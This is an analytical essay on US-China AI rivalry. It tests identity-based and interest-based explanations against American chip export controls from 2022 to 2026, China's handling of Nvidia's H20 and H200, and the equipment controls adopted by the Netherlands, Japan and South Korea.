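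In *The Fall and Rise of Techno-Globalism* (2021), Webster and Sherman thought a permanent split of the world into technological blocs would be unlikely, costly and impractical, because the technologies on each side depend heavily on each other.

### Who gains from the race story

Some writers on the interest side look at the people who say America is in an AI race with China. Transformer reports that Sam Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in public money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that a California bill to require safety tests would let China take the lead. Aschenbrenner set up an investment fund based on his thesis, and the fund reportedly now manages more than $1.5 billion.

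Povolny likewise names profit as the real driver of the race. He adds that both governments benefit from the race narrative because Beijing can advertise its technical skill and Washington can justify spending. *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative* (He and Heeks) reviews the wider literature and finds that the "cold war" framing comes largely from officials and commentators who treat AI as a matter of national security. Critics reply that the framing exaggerates China's abilities and promotes commercial interests.

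The story may be true even if the people telling it have a motive to do so. Transformer accepts that some of those who warn about China sincerely believe what they say. Their motive is still a good reason to look for evidence from people who don't share it, and Chinese policy documents are an obvious place to start.

China's main plan for AI in the economy, the AI+ Initiative, doesn't mention AGI, and in the five-year plan released in March 2026 the government promises only to "explore development paths" towards it. The government also hasn't tried to bring the country's compute under central control, which Transformer considers necessary for any serious state-led attempt at AGI. This is fairly good evidence that China isn't yet racing to AGI in the way Aschenbrenner expected. It is much weaker evidence against rivalry in general, because China has said since 2017 that it wants to lead the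 world in AI by 2030, and its army could benefit from better AI that falls well short of AGI.

Companies also have conflicting commercial interests in export controls. Nvidia calls the controls "misguided" and argues that America wins by selling its technology to the world. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and wants the controls tightened, a position that ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* compares to religious dogma. Transformer is connected to the debate through its main funder, which also paid for two research organizations that appear to have shaped the Biden administration's thinking on China.

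Nvidia and Anthropic both want America to win the AI race, but they disagree about selling chips to China. So a forecaster who knows only that U.S. officials believe in the race can't tell whether they will allow those sales. It probably helps more to know which companies and researchers have close ties to the officials in charge. Appointments and donations are public, so forecasters can use them as early indicators.

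Belief in a race may still affect policy by provoking the other side. At a 2025 conference in Shanghai, a Chinese participant complained that the new American AI plan, which opens by declaring a race for global dominance, had made it harder for people in China to argue for safety measures.

### How the three powers describe the competition

In *Great power competition for global leadership in artificial intelligence (AI)*, Landwehr-Matlé, Oppermann and Lambach (2026) studied how governments describe the competition. They compared 81 official American, Chinese and EU documents from 2016 to mid-2023, including national strategies and white papers. They looked in each document for a setting (what the world is like), protagonists (who the other powers are and what they want) and a plot (what the government hopes to achieve, and how).

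*Narratives of "Tech Wars"* (Lambach, Landwehr-Matlé and Oppermann, 2023), a pilot study, describes how the three researchers built their categories for sorting passages. They all read the same three texts, one from each power, compared results and revised the categories, then repeated the exercise. One category records whether a passage presents world politics as confrontational, competitive or cooperative. Others record whether AI appears as an opportunity or a danger, and whether the passage treats it mainly as an economic or a security matter.

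| | United States | China | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| World | Competitive, often confrontational | Mostly competitive | Fiercely competitive, with more cooperation |
| Own role | Leader under challenge | Challenger catching up | One leader among several |
| Emphasis | Global leadership and military superiority | Economic development and national "rejuvenation" | Competitiveness, rights and trust |
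| Other powers | China is the main rival; the EU is like-minded but difficult | The US is the leader to overtake; the EU is a regulator and a market | The US is a competitor and partner; China is a systemic rival, with some cooperation possible |

The United States and the EU are both democratic, yet they describe China differently. Their descriptions fit their positions in the AI industry at least as well as their systems of government. The United States leads and wants to stay ahead, China wants to catch up, and the EU, which has fewer leading AI companies, hopes to write the rules.

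Landwehr-Matlé and colleagues don't think material interests explain everything, because all three powers also want the status of an AI leader. Status is hard to assign to either model. A government can want status just as it wants revenue, but status depends on how others see that government, which is closer to what Wendt meant by identity.

Official documents also reflect what a government wants others to read. The Chinese documents discuss military uses less than the American ones do, which may reflect China's priorities or its reluctance to discuss them publicly. They also rarely name the United States or the EU. In the pilot, which covered 15 Chinese documents, the researchers often had to infer who was meant by phrases such as "major developed countries".

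In 2023 the researchers called the "AI arms race" a misnomer and thought AI rhetoric was calming down, but in their 2026 article, they found that the documents reinforce expectations of an intensifying race between the United States and China. The 2023 pilot reported results only for China, which may account for some of the difference.

Their most useful finding for a forecaster is that the risk of confrontation depends on the issue. They consider it highest over hardware, data and computing power and lower over research and talent. On standards, they see a mix of rivalry and selective cooperation. A label such as "autocracy" stays the same across issues, so it can't explain why two states would clash over chips but partly cooperate on standards.

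### Predictions to test

Neither side has published a full set of predictions about the decisions that matter most for AI. The predictions below extend the reasoning of the T-12 proposal, NSCAI and Anthropic on one side, and of Moravcsik and the work on hedging on the other. Many of the decisions have already been made, so hindsight could easily influence this list. To limit this, each prediction concerns something on the public record, and the two columns differ wherever possible.

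| Decision | Identity-based prediction | Interest-based prediction |
|---|---|---|
| American chip sales to China | Limits stay or tighten for as long as the Communist Party rules, whoever is president | Limits loosen when they become more costly to American firms or China finds a way to retaliate |
| Controls by the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea | All three match American rules, at about the same time | Each holds back most where its own firms sell most to China, and moves mainly under American pressure |
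| Chips for third countries | Democracies and treaty allies get easier access than autocracies | Access follows money, energy and guarantees against diversion, whatever the regime |
| Technology alliances | Members are democracies, and none joins a Chinese-led group as well | Members have something the supply chain needs, some are autocracies, and some join both groups |
| AI summit declarations | Democracies sign together, and China stays out | Most states sign texts that bind them to little, and those that refuse have AI industries to protect |
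| American and Chinese agreements on AI risk | Talks at most, with no joint commitments | Narrow commitments where both face the same danger and neither gives up an advantage |

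## American chip sales to China, 2022 to 2026

The Communist Party has governed China for as long as the United States has controlled AI chips, so a forecast based on regime type would be the same for every year. But since October 2022, the United States has tightened its controls on chips for China at least five times and loosened them twice. After the second loosening, the Chinese government kept most of the chips out.

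### From the first controls to the H20

BIS issued the first broad controls on 7 October 2022. Exporters needed a licence to send China chips that were fast at both calculating and exchanging data with other chips, and officials would normally refuse one. The rule also covered equipment for making advanced chips. BIS said China was using such chips to develop weapons, speed up military planning and monitor its citizens.

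Nvidia could no longer sell China its A100, then a leading AI chip. Within weeks it was offering the A800, which calculated just as fast but exchanged data slowly enough to escape the rule. BIS closed this gap on 17 October 2023 by judging chips mainly on how fast they calculate. Its measure is total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = trillions of operations per second × length of the numbers in bits

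A chip's total processing performance (TPP) is its speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it processes. Chips process short numbers faster than long ones, and multiplying by length roughly cancels out that difference. Data-centre chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more needed an export licence, as did some less powerful chips with high performance for their area. Nvidia then designed the H20, with a TPP of about 2,400. Its fast memory makes it good at inference (running a finished model), but it is slow at training a new one.

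In December 2024 BIS restricted the fast memory that AI chips rely on, and the next day China banned exports to the United States of three metals used in electronics. The Trump administration took office in January 2025 and at first tightened the controls. In April it told Nvidia that the H20 needed a licence too, because the chip might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. Nvidia expected to lose up to $5.5 billion on inventory and orders.

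Three months later the administration reversed the decision. Nvidia announced on 14 July that officials had promised to grant the licences, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked this to a trade deal over Chinese magnets. In August Trump confirmed that Nvidia and AMD would pay the government 15 per cent of their revenue from these sales, a very unusual condition for an export licence.

### The H200

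Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping met in South Korea on 30 October 2025. On 8 December Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, and said the sales would support American jobs while protecting national security. The H200 has a TPP of about 15,800, more than six times the H20's and more than three times the limit set in 2023.

BIS put the decision into effect in January 2026. For chips with a TPP below 21,000, it stopped refusing licences by default and began reviewing applications case by case. The H200 qualified for this review, but Blackwell, Nvidia's next generation, did not because its TPP was about 36,000. An independent American laboratory had to test the chips, and Nvidia could sell China no more than half as many as it sold in the United States.

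The easing followed months of lobbying by Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) quotes him telling an interviewer in April 2026 that conceding the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country". The chips, made in Taiwan, had to pass through the United States on their way to China so that the US government could collect a 25 per cent tariff. This route also avoided a legal problem, because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports but allows them on imports.

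Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), pressed staff to approve the sales faster, according to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. By May 2026 the U.S. government had approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance.

### The remote-access rule

A Chinese company that can't buy a Blackwell chip can rent time on one in a foreign data centre. The ban on shipping the chip to China doesn't prevent this, because the chip never enters the country. BIS released a rule against such rentals on 15 November 2026, and it took effect four days later. BIS (2026) said the rule was meant to bring remote access into line with the controls on physical shipments.

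The law firm Morrison Foerster set out the details in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides more than 12,000,000 TPP to companies headquartered in China or another country under an American arms embargo. That limit equals about 760 H200 chips, at 15,800 TPP each, or about 330 Blackwell chips.

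This is far fewer than the hundreds of thousands of chips that leading developers use. But the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model, released in December 2024, took only about 2.8 million hours of chip time on the H800, which calculates about as fast as the H200. DeepSeek used 2,048 chips and finished in roughly two months. With 760 chips, it would have needed about five months. The threshold therefore leaves Chinese companies enough rented compute to train a model that was impressive two years ago, but far too little to compete with the best models of 2026.

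The rule also tries to prevent the obvious ways around it. An operator can't stay below the threshold by spreading Chinese customers across several sites that work as one, because BIS adds linked data centres together. A Singapore subsidiary counts as Chinese if its ultimate parent is in China. A data centre that begins serving Chinese customers after it has received its chips is covered as well, and operators already above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence. (The same rule adds licence requirements for five other countries and repeals the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme from the last days of the Biden administration.)

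### China's response

Chinese officials had started discouraging purchases well before the H200 was available. On 31 July 2025, two weeks after Washington agreed to license the H20, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoors", hidden means of tracking or disabling the chip. Nvidia denied that any existed. In August officials urged companies to avoid the H20, especially for government work. Lutnick may have helped their case by saying that the United States wanted Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. In October Huang said that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market for advanced AI chips had dropped from 95 per cent to zero.

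China's government supported Chinese chipmakers at the same time. It had set up a third national chip investment fund, worth about $47 billion, in 2024. In November 2025 Reuters reported that the government had told new state-funded data centres to use only domestic AI chips.

The H200 was a far better product than the H20, but at first it met the same resistance. Reuters reported that Chinese authorities told customs agents in January 2026, the week of the American rule, not to let it in. *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) reported that by July Washington was licensing more buyers but deliveries remained negligible. The first shipments reached ByteDance and Tencent in August under Chinese import licences. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that each company had American permission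 for up to 100,000 chips but had to keep most of them outside the mainland.

By early November several large Chinese internet companies had about 10,000 H200s each. Some 600,000 more were in storage in Hong Kong because Beijing would not approve large imports, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). The 600,000 figure comes from two unnamed people and is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. At around $27,000 a chip, the price Reuters reported at the end of 2025, the stockpile would be worth about $16 billion, but Nvidia reported only $2.4 billion in sales of licensed chips to China for the quarter that ended on 25 October. Nvidia may have booked some of the sales earlier or may still own part of the stock. Even if only 300,000 chips were in storage, that would be far more than China had let in.

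On 17 November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping H200s to China and had no plans to resume. Colette Kress, its interim chief executive, gave no reason. Three days later Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said there had been "a paucity of orders from the Chinese". He said they were trying to build their own chip industry and were "probably many years behind" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

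Bessent is probably right about the motive, but demand for the chips in China was strong, and "paucity of orders" suggests it was weak. The government was holding demand back. By the end of October, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan in mainland China, about three times as much as a year earlier, and buyers were using middlemen and indirect routes.

### What explains the timing

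The identity-based prediction, that limits on China would stay or tighten, failed in July 2025 and again that December. A defender could cite the longer trend, which Morrison Foerster describes as a steady expansion of controls since 2022, "albeit in fits and starts". Even at its loosest, the policy has never allowed China to buy Nvidia's best chips. A forecast that sales would be "restricted" would have been right in any month, but Nvidia could not have used it to predict whether it would have any H20 revenue in the autumn of 2025.

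The interest-based prediction was that limits would loosen when they became costly to American firms or when China found a way to retaliate. The first condition explains the policy less well than one might expect. Nvidia has wanted to sell to China throughout, so that wish can't explain why the policy changed, any more than an unchanging identity label can. China, including Hong Kong, also provided about 26 per cent of Nvidia's revenue in its last full financial year before the first controls, but 13 per cent in the last one before the H20 reversal. If this share had decided the policy, Washington should have been most reluctant to restrict sales in 2022.

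Retaliation fits better. Rare earths are metals used in the small, powerful magnets in cars, missiles and factory robots, and China refines about nine-tenths of the world's supply. On 4 April 2025, after Trump raised tariffs, China began requiring export licences for seven of them and for magnets made from them. In May its magnet exports were about three-quarters lower than a year earlier, and Ford had to pause production at a Chicago factory. All this was public before Washington gave way on the H20 in July. China announced much wider controls in October 2025, then suspended them for a year after Trump met Xi.

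| American decision | Direction | What had recently changed | Public how far ahead? |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025: licence required for the H20 | Tighter | China's first rare-earth controls, which pointed the other way | Days |
| July 2025: H20 sales allowed | Looser | Magnet shortages; a meeting between Huang and Trump | Weeks; days |
| December 2025: H200 sales allowed | Looser | Truce with Xi; months of lobbying | Over a month |
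| November 2026: remote-access rule | Tighter | Chip measures in the defence bill; the Nvidia scandal | Four months; 17 days |

Rare earths don't explain every decision. The H20 licence requirement came within days of China's first controls on them, when an interest-based forecaster should have expected Washington to be careful. Perhaps officials had not yet understood how soon factories would run short. The truce was already in place in December 2025, so the H200 decision may have been a reward for keeping it, or the result of lobbying by Huang, who had also met Trump four days before the H20 reversal. Both explanations are based on interests, but a forecaster would do best to watch Chinese export statistics if rare earths decided policy, and visitors to the White House if lobbying did.

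By autumn 2026, the interests favouring tighter controls had grown stronger. On 29 October the *New York Times* reported that American intelligence officials suspected a Chinese executive of passing information to Beijing in a plot that targeted Huang. The executive had links to Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company suspected of steering Nvidia chips to China. Huang acknowledged an affair and resigned on 12 November, according to the timeline *AI and spies* (2026). The Chinese government called the spying claims baseless and accused Washington of using them as a pretext for a technological blockade. Digital Journal's *AI and spies* (2026) reports that Nvidia had reinstated Huang by 23 November.

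The remote-access rule came out 17 days after the first report and took effect the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. The trade talks were a reason to wait, so domestic pressure seems to have outweighed concern for them. The rule probably had other causes besides the scandal. Morrison Foerster notes that people in the industry had expected parts of it, and a text this technical is hard to write in two weeks. Members of Congress had also been pressing for tighter controls since the summer. Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) describes a news conference that leading Senate Democrats held on the subject in September, while Xi was visiting.

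Each group's aims stayed mostly the same throughout. Nvidia and the trade negotiators usually favoured looser controls, and most of the interested members of Congress favoured tighter ones. But the urgency of each concern, which Bueno de Mesquita's forecasting method calls salience, changed. Magnet exports are a fair advance measure of salience for July 2025. Nobody had an advance measure for the scandal, and neither model could have predicted it.

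Moravcsik's point about divided governments also applies here. BIS said the remote-access rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, although BIS normally writes its own rules. Bessent had voiced disagreement with Lutnick over chips, though he later played it down. Commerce Department staff had been hurrying H200 licences through, so a forecaster who followed only that department would have expected the opposite of what happened in November.

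### Why China was the target

Regime type helps explain why Washington restricts chip sales to China at all. BIS cited surveillance and human rights as reasons for its 2022 controls, and the remote-access rule applies to countries under an American arms embargo. The United States stopped selling arms to China in 1989, after the Chinese army killed protesters in Beijing. China's legal status as a restricted destination therefore stems partly from how its government treats its own citizens.

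The Chinese Communist Party was also in power in 1983, when the Reagan administration relaxed technology controls on China because it wanted a partner against the Soviet Union. Vietnam is also a one-party communist state, yet under the 2023 rule BIS would normally approve chip licences for Vietnam and refuse them for China. A prediction based only on communist rule would have treated the two countries alike. Unlike Vietnam, China has armed forces that could challenge those of the United States and AI companies that could make full use of the chips.

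The United States treated Japan, a democratic rival, more mildly than China. In the 1980s Japanese companies overtook American ones in memory chips, and Washington responded with tariffs and a 1986 agreement to open the Japanese market. It did not try to stop Japan from buying advanced American computers. This is some evidence that a democracy gets milder treatment when it becomes a technological rival. However, Japan also relied on American troops for its defence and posed no military threat, so leniency could have been predicted from either its interests or its identity.

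A forecaster predicting which country Washington will target should therefore consider both a country's government and its power. China's government makes American officials more suspicious of its power, but without that power they would have much less reason to impose costly controls. A constructivist would call "rival" a judgement about identity, but that judgement had appeared in American national security strategies since 2017.

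### The forecast that China would buy

An interest-based forecaster could easily have got China's response wrong. Chinese developers were short of compute, and no Chinese chip could match the H200, especially in training, so it was natural to predict that China would buy as many as Washington allowed. Both sides of the American debate seem to have assumed this. Opponents of the sales wanted to deny Chinese laboratories compute, and Huang warned against giving up a valuable market. Both arguments are weak if China refuses the chips. A forecaster who in December 2025 gave a 90 per cent chance that China would approve large-scale H200 imports by the following November would have had a Brier score of 0.81, far worse than the 0.25 for answering 50 per cent.

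The forecast fails because China also has a longer-term interest in developing its own chipmakers. They need customers, for revenue and to find flaws in their products, and every large order for Nvidia chips takes some of those customers away. Developers who write software for Nvidia's chips also find it harder to switch later, which was the point of Lutnick's remark about addiction.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how the two interests lead to opposite predictions. Suppose that buying H200s benefits China by 10 a year for two years, until domestic chips catch up, but that the lost orders then harm its chip industry by 4 a year for eight years.

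- Over two years: 2 × 10 = 20
- Over ten years: 20 − (8 × 4) = −12

A government acting from interest should buy American chips if it looks two years ahead and refuse them if it looks ten years ahead, so a forecaster also has to say how far ahead China will look. Companies such as Alibaba, which compete with each other every month, tend towards the shorter view, but the Chinese state controls imports and can impose the longer view on them. Moravcsik's theory suggests that powerful private companies should get their way more often than they did here.

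For a forecaster in December 2025 trying to judge which view would win, the instruction to state-funded data centres was better evidence than the treatment of the H20, the most obvious indicator. The instruction, which Reuters reported a month before Trump's announcement, applied to foreign AI chips of any quality, so it showed that the government was willing to go without good chips to build up its own industry. The treatment of the H20 was ambiguous because Huawei's leading AI chip was about five times as fast on paper, and officials might have rejected the H20 simply for being slow.

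The American record also gave Chinese officials good reason to expect Washington to cut off the H200. In less than three years, Washington had cut off sales of the A100, then the A800 and H800, and then the H20, after first letting Chinese companies buy them. Ten months after the January rule, Nvidia was no longer shipping the H200.

These indicators would have pointed towards limited purchases, which is roughly what happened. In July 2026, Chinese officials told companies they could buy some H200s for training but should prioritize Chinese chips for inference, according to a report in The Information cited by AsiaOne. Total approvals might come to fewer than 200,000 chips. So China let in foreign chips mainly for work its own chips could not do. Asking whether Chinese chips were good enough for training, and separately for inference, would have produced a better forecast than asking whether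 China "wants" Nvidia chips.

The right indicators are easy to choose in hindsight, and there are other possible explanations. China may have been holding out for Blackwell, which would make its refusal a bargaining position and not a long-term plan. Chinese companies have also ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, a weaker product that American rules allow, with a combined list price of over $35 billion. If Beijing lets most of those in, self-reliance will seem less likely to be its main motive, since the cards could take business from Chinese chipmakers.

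Identity does no better at explaining the refusal. The same communist government had let its companies buy $4.6 billion worth of H20s in a single quarter at the start of 2025, so distrust of American suppliers does not follow simply from its being communist.

### Chip bills in Congress

On 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, the Republican chair of the Senate Banking Committee, first endorsed stricter limits on chip sales to China (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). According to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026), Scott was the last lawmaker who had to approve the measures before Congress could attach them to the annual defence bill. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so adding proposals to it is a good way to enact ones that might never pass alone. As of 4 December the final text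 had not appeared, both chambers still had to vote on it, and Trump still had to sign it.

The package contains three measures:

- The AI OVERWATCH Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, restrict remote access, and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips.
- The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require location tracking or stock checks for advanced chips sent abroad, to catch diversion.
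- The MATCH Act, which the Dutch government opposes, would cover Tokyo Electron's machines as well as ASML's. Negotiators have softened it, so companies would need American permission to service restricted machines in China instead of facing a complete ban.

These measures predate the scandal. By mid-July, Senator Jim Banks, a Republican, had secured a place for the AI OVERWATCH Act in the Senate's version of the defence bill (WBIW, *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA*, 2026). Within days, Beijing objected that the plans threatened global supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026). In September, Nvidia and AMD were still lobbying the White House to remove or weaken the chip provisions (Mills, *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD*, 2026). Such lobbying had worked in 2025, when Nvidia, with White House support,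 got a similar proposal, the GAIN AI Act, taken out of the defence bill.

The scandal made that harder to repeat. In *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress*, Scissors and Wong (2026) urged lawmakers to use the scandal to close loopholes. At a televised Senate hearing on 3 December, Huang admitted that people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China. Banks said Nvidia had spent $5 million fighting his earlier bill and asked why Huang now supported the new one.

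Nvidia's interests could explain its support for a ban fairly simply. It already can't sell Blackwell chips to China and has told investors to expect no revenue from the country, so a ban would cost it little for now. Opposing one would also annoy the senators who are investigating the company. If these interests are the reason, Nvidia's support should fade once China starts buying its chips again.

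Congress has been more consistent than the president, and a forecast based on China's label works better for Congress. Banks and Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, agree on little else, but both want the restrictions. This consistency probably comes partly from real distrust of the Chinese government. Members of Congress also risk less than the president, who has to negotiate with Xi and would take most of the blame if American factories ran out of magnets. The bill would prevent Trump from offering Xi Blackwell chips in return for rare earths for 18 months.

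## How the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea responded to American chip controls

When BIS stopped American firms from selling China equipment for advanced chips in October 2022, Chinese factories could still order from ASML and Tokyo Electron, so Washington needed the Dutch and Japanese governments to adopt similar rules. It also had to decide what to do about South Korea's Samsung and SK Hynix, which make a large part of their memory chips in China with American machines. All three countries are democracies with American defence treaties, so the identity-based prediction was that they would all cooperate with Washington, while the interest-based prediction was that those with the most sales to lose in China would cooperate least.

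### The Netherlands

The Dutch had already faced a smaller version of this request. ASML is the only company that makes extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which are needed to print the most advanced chips. In 2018 the Dutch government licensed the sale of one, worth about $150 million, to a Chinese customer. Reuters' *Trump administration pressed Dutch hard to cancel China chip-equipment sale* describes how Washington tried to stop it. At the time, American law generally covered a foreign product only if American parts made up more than 25 per cent of its value. The Commerce Department audited the machine and found it fell below that threshold, so American officials had to rely on persuasion. They held at least four rounds of talks, and in July 2019 the White House gave Prime Minister Mark Rutte an intelligence report on what could follow if China acquired the technology. The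 licence had expired unused a few weeks earlier, and the Dutch government did not renew it. The American ambassador later confirmed the pressure publicly, according to DutchNews.nl's *US ambassador confirms pressure to refuse ASML export licence for China* (2020). ASML has never shipped an EUV machine to China.

In January 2023 the United States, the Netherlands and Japan reached an understanding on chipmaking equipment, but didn't publish it. On 8 March the Dutch trade minister told parliament in a letter that ASML would need licences to export its most advanced immersion machines, and the rule took effect on 1 September. The letter mentioned neither China nor the United States. *Japan and the Netherlands Announce Plans for New Export Controls*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, suggests that the Dutch hoped to avoid retaliation. In its *Statement regarding additional export controls*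 (2023), ASML told investors to expect no material effect.

In October 2023 Washington went further by itself and cut the 25 per cent threshold to zero for some older immersion machines bound for advanced Chinese factories, so ASML had to apply to the Commerce Department to sell them. Three Dutch parties demanded that the cabinet stand up for the company, according to Curaçao Chronicle's *Dutch politicians angered by U.S. move to block ASML exports to China*. In September 2024 the Dutch government extended its own licensing to these machines. It cited security and stressed that officials would judge each application separately, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *The Netherlands expands export control measure for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2024). The change also let ASML apply in The Hague again instead of Washington. The Dutch were thus recovering control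 over their own exports, which a forecaster would miss by counting the change only as a second act of alignment.

The allies have resisted most over servicing. Chipmaking machines need constant calibration and new parts. American toolmakers may not provide this at China's most advanced factories, but ASML and Tokyo Electron may. The Biden administration was pressing the Dutch to stop by April 2024. Hawkins, Koc and Leonard (2025), in *Trump team seeks to toughen Biden's chip controls over China*, report that the two governments reached a handshake agreement, from which the Dutch backed away after Trump won the election. Trump's officials raised the subject again with both allies early in 2025. Both still allow servicing, according to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*

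### Nexperia

The Dutch government took a much bolder step on 30 September 2025, when the economic affairs minister invoked a 1952 law to gain a veto over decisions at Nexperia, a Nijmegen chipmaker owned by the Chinese company Wingtech. Carmakers use hundreds of Nexperia's simple chips in every vehicle. The minister was concerned that the company's chief executive was moving technology and production to China. A Dutch court suspended the chief executive soon afterwards.

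American pressure was part of the background. Wingtech was on a US trade blacklist, and the day before the Dutch order, BIS extended it to firms at least half owned by blacklisted companies. Court papers showed that American officials had told the Dutch in June that Nexperia would probably need a new chief executive to qualify for an exemption.

Nexperia packages about 70 per cent of its chips in China. China banned their export on 4 October, and carmakers were warning of stoppages within weeks. China agreed to resume exports after Trump and Xi met at the end of October, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Dutch tech giant ASML posts bumper profits, eyes bright AI future* (2026). The Dutch minister suspended the order on 19 November, but the court's measures stayed in force.

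Either model could have predicted the Dutch government's intervention in Nexperia, but only the interest model explains why the government suspended it seven weeks later. The location of Nexperia's chip packaging was an unusually good advance indicator because anyone could have looked it up.

### Japan

Japan announced its rules three weeks after the Dutch letter, but they took effect before the Dutch rules, on 23 July 2023. They cover 23 types of equipment, including machines for lithography, deposition, etching and cleaning. The trade minister said Japan did "not have one particular country in mind", and the rules apply to every destination. But exporters can get simpler bulk licences for 42 friendly countries and territories, which do not include China.

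Japan had good reason not to name China. In 2010, during a dispute over islands that both countries claim, China held up rare earth shipments to Japan for about two months. Japan has since found other suppliers for part of its needs. But China still has a near monopoly on refining the heavy rare earths that high-performance magnets need, according to the Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica*. In 2024, when Washington wanted tighter controls, Toyota reportedly warned Japanese officials that China might cut off critical minerals. Hawkins and colleagues report that Japan's opposition led the Biden administration to drop a plan to bar the Chinese memory maker CXMT from buying American technology.

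Relations between Japan and China have worsened since November 2025, when Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi suggested that Japan's military could intervene if China attacked Taiwan. In June 2026 China banned exports of goods with military uses to 20 Japanese organizations and put 20 more on a watch list, citing Japan's "re-militarization" (China Daily, *China tightens dual-use export controls on Japanese entities*, 2026). In September it began demanding deposits of up to 99.2 per cent on imports of a Japanese chipmaking chemical (Chan and Yamaguchi, *Japan protests as China slaps new measures against its exports*, 2026).

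Japan's caution over chip equipment therefore hasn't protected it from Chinese trade measures. Tokyo may now tighten its export controls because it thinks it has little left to lose, or hold back because it expects the next round of Chinese measures to be worse.

### South Korea

South Korea published no comparable equipment list in 2023, and the American government made most of the decisions that affected South Korean firms. By common industry estimates, Samsung's plant in Xi'an makes around 40 per cent of its flash memory, which stores files. SK Hynix's plant in Wuxi makes a similar share of its DRAM, the working memory in computers. Without American machines, the plants would gradually have become obsolete. BIS gave both companies a one-year waiver in October 2022 and made it indefinite a year later.

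On 29 August 2025 BIS announced that it would withdraw this standing permission at the end of the year, calling the waivers a loophole that put American firms at a disadvantage. It said it would license equipment to keep existing plants running, but not to expand or upgrade them, and it later approved supplies for all of 2026. Weeks before the announcement, the administration had agreed to let Nvidia sell the H20 to China. Washington was tightening its rules on an ally's factories while loosening them for a rival's AI developers, which is very hard to predict from the labels "ally" and "autocracy".

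The South Korean government did have one decision of its own to make in 2023, when China barred the American memory maker Micron from supplying important infrastructure. Washington wanted Samsung and SK Hynix not to take over the lost sales, but the government left that to the companies. China had punished South Korean retailers and tour operators in 2017 over an American missile-defence system, so the government knew that taking sides could bring retaliation. Samsung and SK Hynix did, however, hold back sales and plant upgrades in China after direct pressure from Washington, according to the Elcano Royal Institute.

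### Whether exposure predicted restraint

ASML's sales by country are the best advance indicator available. The table combines figures from the company's accounts, as reported by TrendForce and by ICT Business in *ASML Expects Orders to Surge in 2026*.

| Year | China's share of ASML's machine sales | Dutch policy that year |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 14% | Talks with Washington |
| 2023 | 29% | Licences for the most advanced immersion machines |
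| 2024 | 41% | Licences for some older machines; retreat from the servicing deal |
| 2025 | 33% | Licences for some inspection equipment; servicing continues |
| 2026 | About 20% of all sales (forecast) | Opposition to the MATCH Act |

The Dutch agreed to new limits when China's share of ASML's sales was 14 per cent and backed away from a further one when it was 41 per cent, as the interest model predicts. However, the share is a flawed measure of Dutch interests because the controls themselves affected it. It rose partly because Chinese chipmakers hurried to buy machines before new rules could stop them. The share is also hard to forecast. In July 2025 ASML expected China to provide about 25 per cent of that year's sales, but the figure was 33 per cent, according to Caixin Global's *ASML expects China revenue drop following backlog fueled surge* (2026).

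The expected fall in ASML's Chinese business in 2026 should have made the Dutch more willing to compromise, but it hasn't. The MATCH Act, however, would take away most of the Chinese business that remains. ASML's *Financial performance*, part of its annual report, forecast total sales of €34–39 billion for 2026. China's expected share, a fifth, would be about €7–8 billion, so the $9 billion that IO+ estimated to be at risk is nearly all of it.

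ASML must earn much less than 25 per cent of its revenue from servicing in China, because its annual report gives 25 per cent as the share from services and upgrades worldwide. ChinaTalk's figure of up to 25 per cent for allied firms' servicing in China is therefore too high for ASML. The Dutch have nonetheless defended servicing harder than they defended sales of new machines, as one would expect from Moravcsik's point that people fight hardest for what they already have.

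Across the three countries, exposure to the Chinese market only partly matches how far each government went. China provided about a quarter of Tokyo Electron's sales in the year to March 2023, compared with 14 per cent of ASML's. Yet Japan's rules took effect before the Dutch ones and covered more kinds of machine, partly because Japan makes more kinds. South Korea did the least, and its firms were probably the most exposed, since they had whole factories in China as well as sales there. SK Hynix earned around 30 per cent of its revenue in China in those years.

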